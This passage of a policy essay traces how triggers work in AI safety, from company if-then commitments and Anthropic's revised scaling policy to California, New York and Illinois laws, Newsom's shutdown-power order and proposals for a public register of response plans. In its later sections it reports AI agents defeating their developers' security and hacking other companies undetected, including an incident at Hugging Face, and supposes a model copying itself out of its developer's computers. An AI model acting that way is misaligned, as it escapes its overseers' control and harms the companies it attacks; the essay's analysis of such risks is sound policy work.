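One indicator, the number of barrier closures, jumped early. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, about as many as the agency thinks it can manage in a year while keeping the barrier reliable. River floods caused 41 of those closures, and high tides only nine. The agency did not rush to replace the barrier, which would have been an expensive reaction to weak evidence from one exceptionally wet winter. It plans to stop closing the barrier for river floods from about 2035. In 2023, after a ten-year review, it also moved the original plan's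 deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050.

The agency did this without waiting for a deadly flood, which is good evidence that a trigger can work. The evidence is weaker for the most expensive decision, which is still more than a decade away. A trigger in the plan also obliges officials to reconsider but doesn't fund construction.

### Company promises with triggers

AI companies adopted a similar idea in 2023, called an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, it will hold the model back until certain protections are in place. Supporters hoped that both sceptics and pessimists could accept this promise, because it would require little of a company if the dangerous abilities never appeared.

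Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous before its precautions were ready. It left the highest levels undefined, but promised to define each one before training a model that might need it. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

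In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This triggered the first use of the company's third safety level, under which it released the model. Anthropic had already prepared the protections, so it did not have to stop.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits all three companies with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. He also notes that Anthropic had said it could lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. This exception makes sense if one company's restraint is useless when a rival has none, but it also means that the least careful company can weaken everyone else's promises.

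Anthropic replaced the central promise in version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strongest protections are now industry recommendations. The promise to hold back now depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. In exchange, the company agreed to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

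Anthropic's explanation was that the world had not developed as it had assumed when it wrote the first policy. Governments had acted slowly, and evaluation results often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company also thought that it would need government help to achieve the security required at the highest levels, and that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

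People who work on AI safety disagreed about the lesson. Defenders of the approach concede that political support for slowing AI fell well short of what they had hoped for, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now look untenable. They consider this an even bigger setback for campaigns for an immediate pause, which in their view achieved nothing. They say that testing for dangerous abilities and adding protections to match changed how companies behave, and that parts of this approach appear in California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

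Critics argue that modest measures displace stronger ones, more by drawing away talent than by affecting public opinion. They think company policies and evaluations occupied people who could have campaigned for liability, taxes on computing or a moratorium on data centres. They add that no legislature has passed a law under which a dangerous test result triggers a restriction, and that nobody has worked out how to write one. Even those who believe in the displacement effect are unsure how large it is. One critic first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around the company's policy, then lowered the estimate to 15 or 20%.

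Version 3 of Anthropic's policy weakens the case that voluntary promises grow stronger with time. The trigger worked in 2025, when compliance was manageable, but Anthropic removed the promise to pause before it had to bear the full burden of keeping it. Unlike the Environment Agency, which protects London from flooding, Anthropic has rivals that can gain by taking fewer precautions. The policy may still have helped by giving lawmakers a tested format for the safety frameworks they later made compulsory.

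### Three states, three laws

New York and Illinois passed laws similar to SB 53 within a year:

| State | Governor signed | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | 15 days | None |
| New York | December 2025 | 72 hours | One, when a developer becomes large enough |
| Illinois | July 2026 | 72 hours | Every year |

The requirements become stricter down the table, as we would expect if modest laws lead to stronger ones. Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modelled its law on the other two and added the country's first yearly audits. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. Anthropic supported the bill, but TechNet, an industry group, objected that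 the audits would make private firms reach highly subjective judgements about safety.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law before she signed it in December. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the final penalties as $1 million and $3 million. California's modest law therefore seems to have been part of the reason New York's became weaker, since companies that have to follow two laws will ask for them to match, and it is easier to match the weaker one.

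SB 53 was also a retreat from an earlier bill. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, recalls that a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying then weakened SB 53 as well. SB 53 therefore did not create the demand for stronger measures, because most California legislators had already voted for them. It may, however, have made those measures easier to carry out.

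### From the summer's incidents to a shutdown power

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider four:

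1. placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories;
2. having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent cases of lost control.

The order also set deadlines for two laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to accept an audit. The laws establish the auditors first, and a later law could require developers to use them. This is close to a pathway, except that no signal triggers the next step.

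The agency's recommendations went further than the order. According to the Governor of California, the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

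These are still recommendations. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a law that Becerra signed in 2027 would ordinarily start in 2028. Moses notes that a faster start would need a two-thirds vote, emergency powers or some other special route. The US Department of Justice, which has a task force targeting state AI laws, could also challenge any binding requirement.

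### Calls to set the pace

AI developers also began asking for stronger measures. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

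Their reason was that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given much the same reason for weakening its promise. The letter can be read as a collective if-then commitment that leaves governments to develop the response.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The 2023 policy relied on willingness, but on 30 November Amodei called on Congress to make restraint compulsory. He proposes a wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one, an if-then rule that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The rule is far milder than the US–Chinese agreement in Plan A, and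 Amodei opposes a general pause.

The proposals have made little progress so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. It also reports that Democrats, whose leaders favour a bill, will control both chambers of Congress from January. President Trump could still veto what they pass.

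### Earlier laws or alarming incidents?

The incidents of 2026 are the obvious alternative explanation for this sequence. Newsom's order cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, as well as apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Eight days after he signed it, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Newsom had rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024 but asked for one in 2026. SB 53 had taken effect only that January and had not yet produced a public summary that could have changed his mind.

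OpenAI's position changed for a similar reason. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills on the company's behalf, including some it had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI's capabilities and did not say that experience with SB 53 had reassured anyone about the cost of regulation.

Illinois is harder to explain this way. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), its legislature passed the bill in May, and the governor signed it on 6 July, before OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. But other events had already caused alarm. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House mentioned a mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. So states were passing stricter versions of one another's rules before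 the best-known incident, but they might not have done so without these earlier events.

Congress is a rough comparison. It saw the same incidents and heard the same appeals from AI executives, but it had no law to amend and passed nothing. California had a law, an office that received reports, and a definition of "critical safety incident" that officials could see was too narrow. Within four months of the Hugging Face incident, it had a detailed list of amendments. Party politics could explain much of this difference, since Democrats run California and a Republican president opposes strong regulation. An earlier law is also not necessary, since Massachusetts is considering a frontier safety law without having had one before.

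Most likely, incidents created the demand for stronger measures in 2026 and earlier laws shaped the response. SB 53 was a specific law that officials could fix and a model that companies were willing to see copied. Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for states agreeing on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. But little of the evidence behind the 2026 proposals came from reports that SB 53 required.

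The sequence counts against the strongest displacement claim, that a modest law reliably satisfies the demand for action. If that were true, California should have been among the last places to propose a shutdown power. Weaker forms of displacement remain possible. Without SB 53, California might have adopted that power sooner, and New York might have kept its original penalties. One year of dramatic incidents also can't show what happens to a modest law when nothing goes visibly wrong, which is when complacency would do the most damage.

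The law has also won support from people who might have resisted a stricter one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Those who support it as a starting point may still oppose the next step. People who fear overregulation can fairly say their prediction also came true, since a law that required documents led within a year to a proposal for shutdown powers. Whether that is a good or a worrying result depends on how dangerous the models are.

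### Triggers that stop at one company

A pathway would make this less dependent on the news, but Mengesha argues that AI policy lacks one. The companies' triggers are internal and separate for each type of hazard, so they don't cover dangers that cross from one type to another, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers but failed to improve itself, nobody would know whether to treat this as an emergency. The policies also don't specify what other companies, cloud providers or governments would each do next. Mengesha bases this argument on reading the policies and doesn't measure how often such gaps have caused harm, but the confusion over whether anyone had to report the Hugging Face incident fits it well.

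Mengesha thinks companies have a reason to leave these plans vague. Holding back hurts the company that does it, while everyone shares the benefit, and a published trigger removes room to negotiate with regulators and rivals. This vagueness makes cooperation harder. He cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the danger point lies, even among those who understand the stakes and want to cooperate.

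He proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge would look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a service. A company might also post a bond and lose it if its trigger was met and it did nothing. Filing a plan should cost little, and drills for cyberattacks and power failures are useful even if AI turns out to be ordinary. Bonds are a heavier burden, and a badly chosen trigger could make a company pay for a false alarm.

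AI also leaves much less time between signal and danger than the Thames does. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and two more to implement, and AI's ability at some dangerous task doubles every six months. Lawmakers would have to start when that ability was only 1/256 of the dangerous level, when few people would believe in the threat. If they passed the law in advance and an agency could use its powers within three months, they could set the trigger at about 71% of the dangerous level. Officials could then wait for much better evidence, but voters would have to accept a power before anyone had shown a need for it.
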